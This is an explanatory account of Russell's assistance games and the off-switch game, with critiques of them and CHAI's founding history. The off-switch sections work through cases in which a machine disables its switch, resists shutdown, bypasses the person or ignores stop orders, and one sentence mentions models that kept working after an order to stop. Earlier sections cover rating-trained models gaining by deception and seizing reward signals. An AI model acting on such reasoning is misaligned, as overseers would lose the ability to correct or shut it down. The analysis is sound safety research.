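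Teaching matters less in this game than the example suggests, because nearly all the benefit comes from Robbie watching Harriet and pursuing her objective. If Robbie couldn't see what Harriet made, her average payoff over all values of t would be $51.50. If Robbie watches and Harriet acts as if she were alone, the average rises to $69.00. Teaching raises it to $69.27, and telling Robbie the exact value of t would add less than another cent.

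Robbie acts on the average value of t because it will learn nothing more before the game ends. Its remaining uncertainty doesn't make it cautious, and the same was true of the route planner that could learn nothing more about its driver. The machine on Russell's 2015 slides was cautious because he made it averse to risk. In the 2016 game, a robot has a reason to ask or wait only if it can still learn more.

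Russell writes that this is the game's only equilibrium, but there is at least one other, in which Harriet and Robbie use the opposite code. Harriet makes 2 staples when she strongly prefers paperclips, and Robbie, knowing this, makes 90 paperclips. If t is 0.9, she gets $82.80 with the natural code and $81.20 with the reversed one, and neither player can gain by switching alone. If Harriet uses the natural code while Robbie uses the reversed one, he misunderstands her and makes 90 staples, and she gets a total of $10.80, even though they share a goal and each follows a sensible strategy.

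The solution that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give is the best the players could do if they agreed on their strategies before Harriet saw θ. They admit that nobody can program a human to follow her half of the agreement, and they leave the question of how two independent players come to understand each other to later work.

### Orders and ratings as evidence

Russell argues that a machine that doesn't know what people want can still be useful, because it can treat whatever they do, including giving it orders, as evidence of their preferences. Suppose Harriet stops at a gas station in the desert and tells Robbie, a robot, to fetch coffee, but the station has none and the nearest town is 200 miles away. A machine that took the order as its goal would go to the town and return ten days later with the coffee dried up. Robbie instead takes the order to mean that Harriet prefers coffee to no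 coffee if nothing else changes. Her request also suggests that she thinks there is coffee nearby at a reasonable price. Since there is none, Robbie should go back and tell her.

In the workshop slides *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell says that a reward signal from a person, such as a rating, also gives the machine information rather than reward. If the signal were the reward, a clever enough machine would do best by seizing control of the signal or of the person who sends it. In an assistance game, a machine that faked its own ratings would gain nothing and lose its source of information about how well it was doing.

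This is the main difference from training language models on human ratings. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) argue in *AssistanceZero* that such training can reward deception and usually rates one reply at a time. A model therefore has little reason to ask what the user meant, since a question helps only with later replies. In an assistance game, a convincing wrong answer gets no reward, and a good question is rewarded if it improves the next answer.

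Rating whole conversations would give a model more reason to ask questions, but a model trained to maximize raters' approval could still gain by deceiving them. Assistance games have a different problem, which is that something has to calculate the true payoff during training, even though the assistant can't see it. This is possible if the designers choose the person's goal themselves, and the Minecraft experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues depends on their doing so.

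### A house in Minecraft

Earlier researchers had mostly solved assistance games with around ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid. Laidlaw and colleagues, who include Russell and Dragan, used a simplified version of the building game Minecraft. A person builds a house out of blocks in a space of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, and only the person, not the assistant, can see the blueprint. Both players gain 1 point for every correct change to a block and lose 1 for every incorrect change. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, but real houses have a lot of structure, so the assistant can infer a good deal about the rest of a house from a few walls.

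An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement learning method built essentially none of the house, and with several improvements to the training it built about 7 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues think the method failed because the assistant had to learn to guess the house and to act on its guesses at the same time, from a very noisy score. Early in training most of its guesses were wrong, so it learned that doing nothing was safest. One of the improvements was to reward the assistant only for the blocks it placed itself. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because such an assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks instead.

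Their own method, AssistanceZero, extends AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero can search because it is given the rules and what counts as winning. An assistant isn't given the person's next action or the correct blocks, so AssistanceZero trains a neural network to predict both, then chooses what to do in a separate step by searching with those predictions. With the same simulated person, the new assistant built 27 per cent of the house and cut the person's work from about 200 block changes to 158.

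They then compared it with assistants trained in the way that companies train language models. One learned to predict what a builder would do next, like a program that completes a programmer's code. Another started from that model and learned to imitate a human expert who had acted as the assistant. For this comparison they used a more realistic simulated builder:

| Assistant | Changes made by the builder | Share of the house built by the assistant |
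|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert assistant | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

Finally, real people built the same house alone and with each of three assistants. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at an average of 3.1 on a scale of 1 to 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They also needed significantly fewer changes with AssistanceZero than they did alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the top blocks, it removed the other top blocks.

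The experiment shows that researchers can now solve an assistance game with a very large number of possible goals, and that the solution helps real people. It is weaker evidence that assistance games beat training on human ratings, because none of the assistants learned from ratings. Laidlaw and colleagues left that method out because it is hard to rate a single action, such as a step to the left. The imitator was also at a disadvantage because it had only nine recorded games with an expert to learn from, while AssistanceZero could practice on as many simulated games as its trainers chose to run.

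They suggest doing the same for language models. Each message in a conversation would be an action, and a written description of a task would replace the blueprint. One language model would play the user, and another would read the description and judge whether the assistant had completed the task. For a programming assistant, the goal could be to pass a set of tests the user can't see, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user would miss.

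This would help with questions and with users who are easily fooled. But while counting blocks gives the exact payoff in Minecraft, a language model that judges conversations can make mistakes, and training would reward an assistant for exploiting them. Laidlaw and colleagues say there would be "less incentive for deception", which is weaker than their claim about assistance games in general. The tests are a better substitute for the blueprint, though a program can pass every test and still not be what the user wanted.

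### The assumed human

To learn from what people do, a machine needs to assume something about how their behavior depends on their preferences. If a woman leaves her umbrella at home and gets soaked, a robot that assumes she never makes mistakes will infer that she likes getting wet, while one that assumes she acts at random will learn nothing about her preferences.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a similar trade-off on their grid when they varied how rational the robot assumed its demonstrator to be. The robot did best with an intermediate setting. A robot set to expect random behavior ignored the demonstration. If it was set to expect perfect behavior, many different preferences would have produced the same path, so the demonstrator could not show which were hers.

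Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated builder before they could train an assistant, and they tried eight. They also recorded 18 games played by five people, who had finished 42 per cent of the house on average after five minutes. In the same time, simulated builders trained only to maximize reward had finished 96 or 97 per cent, and they were very poor at predicting what real people did. Builders trained only to imitate the recordings predicted individual actions well, but their small errors added up, and the best predictor among them had finished 17 per cent. The most useful builders combined imitation with planning, and the one that Laidlaw and colleagues chose had finished 44 per cent.

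This worked for building a house from a blueprint, where the researchers knew exactly what each person was trying to do and could see where the simulation went wrong. For most human behavior, nobody knows the goal that exactly. In *Human Compatible*, Russell compares the assumption that humans are rational to an engineer's assumption that a beam is perfectly rigid, which is false but useful as long as the real beam hardly bends. He thinks the assumption about humans is probably much worse. Researchers have started to relax the assumption of rationality. CHAI (2022) lists work on people who are unsure of their own preferences and people who give noisy or partial rewards. The game also needs changes before one machine can serve many people.

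### A prior that leaves out the truth

A robot can learn only preferences that it considered possible at the start. Suppose Robbie is certain that a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to Harriet, but the true value is 12 cents. Robbie offers her 4 paperclips for 1 staple. She sensibly refuses, because she would be giving up a staple worth 88 cents for paperclips worth 48 cents. But she should have accepted at any value Robbie considers possible, so it concludes that she made a mistake. If a paperclip is worth 25 cents, she turned down $1.00 to keep 75 cents, a mistake of 25 cents. If it is worth 30 cents, she turned down $1.20 to keep 70 cents, a mistake of 50 cents. Small mistakes are more likely than large ones, so each refusal raises the probability that Robbie assigns to 25 cents. After enough refusals, Robbie is practically certain that a paperclip is worth 25 cents, more than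 twice its true value.

By then Robbie resembles a machine built on the standard model. It has the wrong objective and no longer has any incentive to ask questions or let Harriet switch it off. More evidence of the same kind only makes it more confident.

The remedy is to rule nothing out, but this is hard to do. Robbie could allow for negative values, in case an injury has left Harriet willing to pay to be rid of staples. But if she values paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents at weekends, no single number describes her preferences. She may also care about things that aren't on Robbie's list, like the color of the sky. Russell suggests that when a machine can't explain someone's decisions by anything it knows about, it should infer that something else matters to them and try to find out what. In 2019 he knew of no working example of such a machine.

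Even so, designers have an easier task than under the standard model, because they only have to write down a set of possible objectives that includes the right one. The Minecraft assistant had more than 10^400 possible objectives, but every one was an arrangement of blocks. It could never have learned that a player wanted to build the roof herself, because the score was the same whoever placed the blocks.

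## The off-switch argument and its assumptions

In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing imagined people keeping intelligent machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Russell answers that a superintelligent machine would think of that too. Like the robot sent to fetch coffee, it would have a reason to disable the switch. Nate Soares and colleagues tried to remove this incentive by altering the machine's utility function, but at best they could make the machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

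*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine would have an incentive to keep its off switch and let a person use it. The four researchers, including Russell, studied this with a small version of the assistance game, which they had defined earlier that year.

### The game and the theorem

The off-switch game has one human, Harriet, and one robot, Robbie. Robbie has an action in mind and moves first. It can:

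- act immediately, bypassing Harriet, for example by disabling the switch;
- switch itself off;
- tell Harriet what it plans to do and wait, so that she can either let it go ahead or switch it off.

The action is worth U to Harriet, and switching off is worth 0. Robbie wants to maximize Harriet's payoff but has only a probability distribution for U. If it acts, it can expect the average value of U. If it waits and Harriet decides correctly, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of whichever is larger, U or 0. The larger of the two is never less than either, so waiting can't be worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better whenever Robbie thinks U could be either positive or negative.

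In an example from *Human Compatible*, retold in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), a robot named Robbie is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Harriet. Robbie thinks that U, the value of the booking to Harriet, is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60. Booking is therefore worth 10 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If Robbie asks first, there is a 60 per cent chance that Harriet approves, and the hotels she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking without asking, because Robbie avoids the hotels she would reject, which make up the other 40 per cent of cases and are worth −20 on average.

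Robbie gains from the switch only because Harriet's decision depends on U. If lightning switched Robbie off 40 per cent of the time, whatever the hotel was like, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 and Robbie would do better to book immediately. A machine that is certain U is 10 also gains nothing by waiting, because it has nothing to learn from Harriet. If there is any chance that she will stop it by mistake, it does better to act.

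On a slide, Russell (2019) reduced the theorem to the claim that the robot has a positive incentive to let people switch it off. That is true if Robbie is uncertain in the right way and Harriet decides correctly. Most objections concern what happens when one of these conditions fails.

### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose Harriet makes the wrong decision with probability p, however much is at stake. When she is right, waiting is worth 18 on average. When she is wrong, she approves the bad hotels and rejects the good ones, so waiting is worth −8 on average. The overall expected value of waiting is therefore 18(1 − p) − 8p, or 18 − 26p. Once p exceeds about 0.31, this is less than the 10 Robbie expects from booking immediately, so he books without asking.

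Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this result and think it is sometimes desirable. A driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, they write, shouldn't offer the toddler a big red off switch. The car has little uncertainty about what it is supposed to do, and the toddler couldn't tell whether something had gone wrong.

They also point out that people may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, Harriet approves the action with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If β is 10, she wrongly approves a hotel worth −5 about 38 per cent of the time, but one worth −40 only about 2 per cent. She is wrong in about 14 per cent of cases overall, and waiting is still worth about 16.5. If she made as many mistakes but spread them evenly, waiting would be worth about 14.4.

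This is a convenient model of human error, but people also make terrible decisions about important things. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, call its assumptions typically unrealistic. They work out what Robbie will do for any beliefs about U and any pattern of human mistakes, and find that the choice depends on just five statistics. But Robbie still needs an accurate estimate of Harriet's reliability, because if it believes she is as unreliable as a toddler, it will override her no matter how sensible she is.

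### What happens as the machine learns

Robbie's reason to ask also fades as it becomes more certain. Suppose it learns about Harriet's taste in hotels, so that the range of values it considers possible narrows while the average stays at 10:

| Robbie's range for U | Value of acting | Value of waiting if Harriet never errs | Error rate above which acting wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 31% |
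| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 10% |
| −2 to 22 | 10 | 10.08 | 0.8% |
| 5 to 15 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In the last row, Robbie gains nothing by asking, so any chance that Harriet would make a mistake is enough to make it act without asking. If U really is between 5 and 15, this does Harriet no harm, because she wants the hotel. Acting without asking is dangerous only if Robbie's confidence is misplaced.

Designers could make Robbie less certain than the evidence justifies, but in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. The researchers conclude that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective.

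Yudkowsky and others at MIRI made the problem of learning into a broader objection, known as *fully updated deference*. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes a machine that thinks one of three utility functions is right and that people know which one. It starts to pursue the first, sees its programmers heading for the off switch, and infers that the first was wrong. It could then guess between the other two or compromise between them, but letting people switch it off may be the best choice, because they will then pursue the right one.

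But the machine can instead avoid shutdown, learn everything it can about what people want, and then pursue that itself. If Harriet makes mistakes 10 per cent of the time, waiting for her decision has an expected value of 15.4 for Robbie. If Robbie could disable the switch, study her until it knew U, and then decide, the expected value would be 18. A machine that can foresee this has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain. In their conclusion, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Harriet's decision is the only source of information about U in their game, and they say that other sources might give the robot a reason to disable its switch, learn from those sources, and then decide.

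If Robbie's conclusions are correct, Harriet gets the 18 too and has little reason to object. But Robbie needs a prior and a rule for interpreting what people do, and Arbital predicts that, for any such rule people know how to write down, Robbie's final conclusions will be far from what people value. Robbie would then resist correction just as a machine with a fixed objective does.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) includes an exchange in which Russell replied to Yudkowsky. Russell argued that the machine in the off-switch game announces its plan unless it is already certain what the human will decide. It does so even if it plans to do nothing and keep observing, since that might use scarce resources or block the train tracks. He asked what the problem would be if the human were certain to find the plan harmless. He also said that a machine could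 become certain of a terrible objective only if its prior assigned zero probability to every better one.

Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops investigating when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. This is a good answer to Russell's claim that uncertainty protects us. Russell has long argued that the uncertainty should be permanent, writing in 2017 that the machine "may never achieve complete certainty" about human values. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* calls this uncertainty crucial to building beneficial machines of any level of intelligence. But if Robbie can't learn anything more about U, it will act on its average estimate of U, like the route planner that could learn nothing more about its driver.

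This unhelpful kind of permanent uncertainty is easy to produce. Suppose Harriet always presses the left button if she wants coffee, and is equally likely to press either button if she doesn't mind what she drinks. Robbie starts by giving each possibility a probability of 50 per cent. When she presses the left button, the probability that she wants coffee rises only to two thirds, even though she has made no mistake. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves more generally that when an action suits two goals, seeing it can leave the machine uncertain which goal the person has, however rational it assumes the person to be.

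The off switch stays useful only if Robbie keeps learning things from Harriet's decisions that it couldn't learn more easily another way. This is plausible for a household robot that keeps meeting new situations, but less so for a superintelligent machine that can predict Harriet's decisions better than she can.

Russell also replied that if the prior rules out Harriet's true utility function but includes one that is 0.1 per cent different, and maximizing that one gives her 99.9 per cent of what she could have had, she is probably much better off than she would be without the machine. That is true, but it measures the difference between the functions by the result. Russell himself argued in 2014 that a small omission from the objective can have a disastrous result, so a 0.1 per cent error in writing down Harriet's preferences could make her lose much more than 0.1 per cent of what she could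 have had.

Yudkowsky grants that a rule for learning values may be much simpler than the values themselves. Russell compares specifying such a rule to writing down a method for finding square roots instead of guessing the square root of a trillion-digit number. Russell is right that this is progress, but Yudkowsky objects that if the rule is wrong, the machine still won't let anyone correct it.

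### When the machine's model is wrong

A machine can be uncertain and still refuse to shut down because of an ordinary programming error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 to a person and a risky one. The risky action is worth 2 if a hidden preference, θ, is 0, and −50 if θ is 1. The machine correctly gives each value of θ a probability of a half. But there is a 10 per cent chance that a programmer got a sign wrong, so that the machine values the risky action at 2 or 54 instead of 2 or −50.

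The faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person tells it about θ. It also ignores an order to shut down, because 2 and 54 are both better than the 0 it would get for being off. There is a 5 per cent chance that the machine is faulty and θ is 1, which lowers the person's expected payoff by 2.5. Even if every other case gave the maximum of 2, together they would raise it by only 1.9, so the person would be better off without the machine. The machine is uncertain about θ throughout, but not about the part of its model that is wrong. Carey says that a wrong prior can have the same effect.

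Suppose the programmers also make the machine obey shutdown orders automatically. The person can tell it to take the safe action and then shut down. A working machine earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, for an average of 0.9. But this works only if the machine can't avoid the situation where it would receive the order. If the faulty machine can get around the switch, it has a reason to. Rewarding it for shutting down doesn't help much, because a large enough reward also makes a working machine shut down when it should be helping.

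Carey describes a check for faulty models that Russell and several colleagues had proposed. The robot obeys orders for a fixed period, then tests whether its model would have predicted them. If not, it keeps obeying from then on. But suppose the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name. It will predict every order perfectly, then take the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will pass the check and never shut down.

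Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, call this a real problem but point out that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly. That is a fair defense of assistance games as a research programme, but a weaker one of an off switch, because people need the switch most when they have implemented something else wrongly. Carey wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that works even if the prior, the reward function or the list of actions is wrong. The machine would also need a reason to keep the module. Carey thinks the assistance-game framework can describe such a system, so the criticism is of relying on uncertainty alone.

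### When each side knows something different

In the original game, Harriet knows everything Robbie knows, and also knows U. A very capable machine would probably know a lot that she doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows, but still assumes that she is rational and shares the machine's payoff. It shows that the machine may then do best by acting without asking.

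In their main example, Harriet wants to delete some files. She knows which version of her operating system she is running, but Robbie doesn't. Robbie knows whether its code is meant for the old version or the new one, but she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and leaving the code unrun is worth 0. Running it is worth:

| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Harriet has version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (her computer crashes) |
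| Harriet has version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

Suppose Robbie always asks. On version 1.0, Harriet expects an average payoff of −1 and refuses. On version 2.0, she expects 2 and approves. The average payoff over all four cases is (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

They can do better if Robbie runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Harriet then knows the code is new whenever Robbie asks, so she refuses on version 1.0 and approves on version 2.0. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75, and no other pair of strategies does as well. Robbie now bypasses her half the time, although neither of them has made a mistake and they want the same thing.

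Giving Harriet more information can even make Robbie ask less. In a second example, the operating system has three possible versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0. If Harriet can see only the first digit, Robbie does best by always asking. If she can see the whole number, Robbie does best by running one kind of code without asking. The extra information helps Harriet by raising the expected payoff from 1 to 4/3, but it also reduces her control.

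The obvious remedy is for Robbie to tell her which code it has. In the first example, she would then approve only the two good combinations, and the average payoff would be (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if the machine can communicate everything it has observed, always deferring is among the best strategies. But if it can send only a limited number of messages, allowing it one more can make it defer less. A superintelligent machine might well know more than it could explain in a reasonable time.

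Garber and colleagues argue that Robbie's strategy is open to objection even if it gives Harriet the highest payoff, because the payoff in the game may not capture everything she cares about. The same difficulty led Russell to want an off switch. When Robbie acts without asking, Harriet has no chance to point out what the payoffs leave out.

### Later rounds and misleading answers

The original game also ends after one decision and assumes that asking Harriet doesn't reduce her utility. Both assumptions affect the result. If Robbie thinks U is between −2 and 22, it gains only 0.08 by asking, so it won't ask if the interruption reduces Harriet's utility by 0.1. Freedman and Gleave also point out that a machine that expects to play again loses future chances to learn and act if someone switches it off.

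Suppose that if Harriet switches Robbie off over the hotel, she also loses later help worth 30. Booking is now worth 10 + 30 = 40. If she considers only the hotel, waiting is worth 18 + 0.6 × 30 = 36, and Robbie does better to book. If she also considers the later help, the total at stake lies between −10 and 90. She approves 90 per cent of the time, and the total averages 45 when she does, so waiting is worth 40.5. The theorem still holds in this case, since waiting is worth half a point more than booking.

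Neth uses the same range, −10 to 90, for a single hotel booking, and adds a small chance that Harriet's answer is misleading. She might be lying or deceiving herself, or Robbie might mishear her. If that chance is more than about 1.2 per cent, Robbie does better to book without asking. However small the chance is, Robbie should stop deferring at some degree of confidence.

The analogy between deferring and learning also fails here. Suppose 2 per cent of answers are misleading and Robbie can hear Harriet's answer before deciding. Robbie is willing to listen, but if she says no, it still expects the hotel to be worth about 2.8 to her, so it has no reason to obey and books anyway.

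Neth also questions whether the machine would choose to learn from the human. The theorem resembles an older result by I. J. Good, that free information never makes an agent worse off in expectation. Good's result assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to learn something that could mislead it. Even an agent that maximizes expected utility may reject free information if it suspects that it will update incorrectly, and exact updating is computationally intractable in general. These are good reasons to doubt a guarantee covering every machine, since they show that a machine would refuse information in some situations, but they don't show that such situations are common.

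The misleading answers are more worrying, because people often misreport what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could reply, as they do about the toddler, that a machine shouldn't always defer to someone who is likely to be wrong. Neth agrees that this looks reasonable if Robbie's prior is reasonable. But the game was meant to protect people who couldn't specify the right reward function, and specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard. Neth concludes that advocates of provably beneficial AI face a dilemma. They can prove interesting guarantees from strong assumptions that real machines may not satisfy, or make weaker assumptions that cover more machines but don't let them prove much.

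### Machines trained by present methods

The theorem describes an agent that has a probability distribution over what a person wants and chooses whatever is best on average. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a decision rule. Astral Codex Ten similarly objects that training by trial and reward has no natural place for uncertainty about human preferences. Russell replied that this is a problem only for deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with methods people can program more directly. He pointed out that AlphaZero already relies on old-fashioned search.

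Yudkowsky accepted that people can train such systems to pursue simple goals in artificial environments, but said that nobody knows how to make one pursue actual paperclips in the outside world. AssistanceZero fits his description of what is already possible, because its goals are structures made of Minecraft blocks.

If a language model asks permission before deleting someone's files, the theorem probably isn't the reason. Its developers may have rewarded it for asking, and it may not ask in situations unlike its training. The models that kept working after a genuine order to stop don't refute the theorem either, because nobody had built them to satisfy its conditions. To apply the theorem to a trained model, developers would need evidence that the model treats an order to stop as information about what people want, even when it is confident that they are wrong.

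Other researchers have tried to make deference a goal in its own right. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives a machine separate utility functions for deferring to people, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting its impact and doing its task. Deference ranks first and the task last, so the machine has a reason to stop even if it has no doubts about its task. Nayebi proves guarantees for games with many steps and incomplete information, but developers would still have to train a network to have those priorities. *The shutdown problem* (2024) uses three theorems to show how hard the task is. They suggest that an agent can meet requirements that look harmless and still tend to interfere with its off switch, either by stopping people from using it or by getting them to use it, even at some cost to itself.

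## Founding the Center for Human-Compatible AI

When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues released the off-switch paper in November 2016, Russell had been running a research center at Berkeley for just under three months. In February 2014 he had hoped only for a short retreat. He first got a conference, then a modest grant and a graduate course.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

In January 2015 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". Russell was one of the chairs. He, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey drafted a paper on what researchers should work on, and attendees suggested changes. The paper became the basis of an open letter in support of the research. By the time *AI Magazine* published the paper that winter, as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark,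 2015), nearly 7,000 people had signed the letter.

The people Russell and his colleagues thank for comments include Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and Horvitz and Selman, who had chaired the skeptical AAAI panel of 2009. They present their paper as a continuation of that panel's work, quoting both its doubts about an intelligence explosion and its call for more research. This made the letter easy to sign, since even someone who thought superintelligence was centuries away could want driverless cars to be safe. Thousands of people signed in support of research on making AI beneficial, but they did not necessarily share Russell's fear of losing control of it.

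### What the research priorities asked for

Much of the paper concerns problems that don't depend on superintelligence. Russell and colleagues wanted forecasts of which jobs machines would take over, and when. They asked what legal framework would suit driverless cars, because if the cars halved the roughly 40,000 deaths a year on American roads, their makers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. They also asked whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law. For computer scientists they distinguished four problems:

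- Verification: did I build the system right?
- Validity: did I build the right system?
- Security: can I stop outsiders from manipulating it?
- Control: if I built the system wrong, can I still fix it?

A typical verification theorem states that if the environment meets certain assumptions, the machine's behavior will meet certain requirements. The machine can still do harm if the assumptions are false or the requirements are wrong. Russell and colleagues take an example from the textbook, a robot vacuum cleaner that has to pick up as much dirt as possible and can also empty its container. If there are 100 grams of dirt on the floor, a robot that picks it all up once scores 100. If it then dumps the same dirt and collects it again nine times, it scores 1,000, but the floor is no cleaner than after the first pass.

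They add that nobody can verify the requirements themselves, because there is no separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check them against. This is an awkward admission for Russell, who would soon promise provably beneficial AI. The assistance game only partly avoids the problem, by making the person's own payoff the requirement.

Russell and colleagues justify the long-term research by comparing it to home insurance, which people buy even though their houses will probably never burn down. They ask how a machine that rewrites itself could verify that its successor would reason reliably, which Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes hard to prove in the obvious way. They also ask how a concept learned in one setting will carry over to a radically different one. They call for containers for untrustworthy systems, and for machines that don't resist being switched off or given a new purpose.

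The paper gives little space to Russell's own specialty, inverse reinforcement learning, which "may offer a viable approach" to teaching machines values, though other methods might work too. Researchers in a dozen fields could use the paper to decide what to work on next, but it didn't supply the technical framework that Russell had told GiveWell was missing.

### A grant and a course

In 2015 the Future of Life Institute awarded Russell $342,727 for a project called "Value Alignment and Moral Metareasoning", using money from Elon Musk and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In the proposal, which Kumar (2016) reproduces in *AI Researcher Stuart Russell*, Russell set out to develop a mathematical framework for studying value alignment and methods for aligning a machine's values with people's. He also wanted to know how much people stand to lose from a given degree of misalignment as machines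 become more capable, and how the limits on human and machine computation affect that loss. The core of his planned technical approach was a cooperative version of inverse reinforcement learning, which he and his colleagues published in 2016.

The "metareasoning" in the title came from Russell's older work on bounded optimality. A machine that assumed people always act in their own best interests might see that there is no cure for cancer and conclude that people don't much want one. A machine therefore has to understand that people want things they don't yet know how to get. Its own time is also limited, so it has to decide how long to think before acting.

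In the spring of 2016, Russell and Dragan taught a graduate course, "Human-Compatible AI", some months before the center took the same name. About 20 doctoral students and 5 undergraduates took part, and a group kept meeting weekly afterwards. In April, Russell also helped run a workshop for 25 people at the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York State. The project's list of events also includes a three-week colloquium series that summer, longer than the retreat he had imagined.

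### The founding grant

Open Philanthropy had grown out of GiveWell, the charity evaluator Russell had spoken to in 2014, and had discussed funding him several times. After it made AI risk a major priority for 2016, the discussions turned to a new academic center. On its page about the grant, Open Philanthropy gives the sum as $5,555,550 over five years and lists seven colleagues who would join Russell:

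| Investigator | University in 2016 | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Berkeley | Rational agents and reasoning under uncertainty |
| Pieter Abbeel | Berkeley | Robot learning |
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley | Interaction between people and robots |
| Tom Griffiths | Berkeley | Mathematical models of human thinking |
| Bart Selman | Cornell | Automated reasoning and planning |
| Joseph Halpern | Cornell | Reasoning about knowledge, and game theory |
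| Michael Wellman | Michigan | Game theory and computational markets |
| Satinder Singh Baveja | Michigan | Reinforcement learning |

This was a good team for working on assistance games, which need both game theory and a realistic account of how people choose. The planned topics went beyond assistance games to include learning values from several sources at once, such as text and video, and handling objectives containing words that nobody has fully defined, such as "health" and "death". The center might also study the structure of human values, given that people are inconsistent and can't think everything through, and conceptual questions such as how to weigh one person's interests against another's. Philosophers have argued about that last question for centuries. None of the eight was a philosopher, but CHAI later added one, Niko Kolodny of Berkeley, as an affiliate.

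Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grant averaged $1.1 million a year. He also had about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. Most of this other funding was already committed or soon would be, and Open Philanthropy understood that he wouldn't announce a center without substantial new money. He had applied to the National Science Foundation for another $7 million to $10 million over ten years. The application probably failed, since CHAI still relied mainly on gifts in 2020.

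Open Philanthropy hoped a well-funded center at a major university would make AI safety an accepted part of machine learning and persuade more researchers to work on it. It also thought Russell was more focused on these risks than any comparably senior, mainstream academic it knew of, and that he was an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field. This assessment seems fair, but Russell had few competitors in 2016, and Open Philanthropy was judging him partly by how closely his concerns matched its own. It would have had much less reason to fund the same ideas from someone unknown, because it wanted the subject to become respectable.

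Open Philanthropy recorded a forecast so that it could check its judgement later. It saw a 50 per cent chance that, two years on, the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers would think the center had a reasonably good reputation. It doesn't seem to have published the result. The reputation condition was probably met, since it required only one favorable adviser and CHAI's researchers had presented papers at several of the main AI conferences by August 2018.

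The spending target is more doubtful. CHAI may well have missed it, because the founding grant covered only a little over half of it and the center grew slowly at first. Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI* lists an assistant director joining in October 2017 and the first research scientist in March 2018. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 for engineers because it believed they could help CHAI make more progress, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Even a clear result would be weak evidence about Open Philanthropy's judgement, since a single event can't show whether 50 per cent was the right probability.

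### What "human-compatible" means

CHAI's goal, according to its *About* page, is to "reorient the general thrust of AI research towards provably beneficial systems". Russell uses "human-compatible" to describe a machine that serves people's preferences while remaining uncertain about what they are.

The vacuum cleaner example shows how this work differs from related research. An engineer working on robustness, in the usual sense, takes the task as given and tries to make the machine do it reliably in unfamiliar conditions. A robust version of the faulty vacuum cleaner would dump and collect dirt on any carpet and in any light. Someone working on AI ethics might ask whether the machine should be allowed to film the household, and who should decide. Russell asks how to build a machine that would learn from the household that they want a clean floor and no filming, and would stop when they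 told it to.

CHAI made a similar distinction in the fall of 2022. Participants in a related workshop on the ethical design of AI considered principles, design and governance. At CHAI's own workshop, according to Russell (2023) in *Progress Report*, 51 people worked on how to build systems that could carry out whatever people decided in such discussions.

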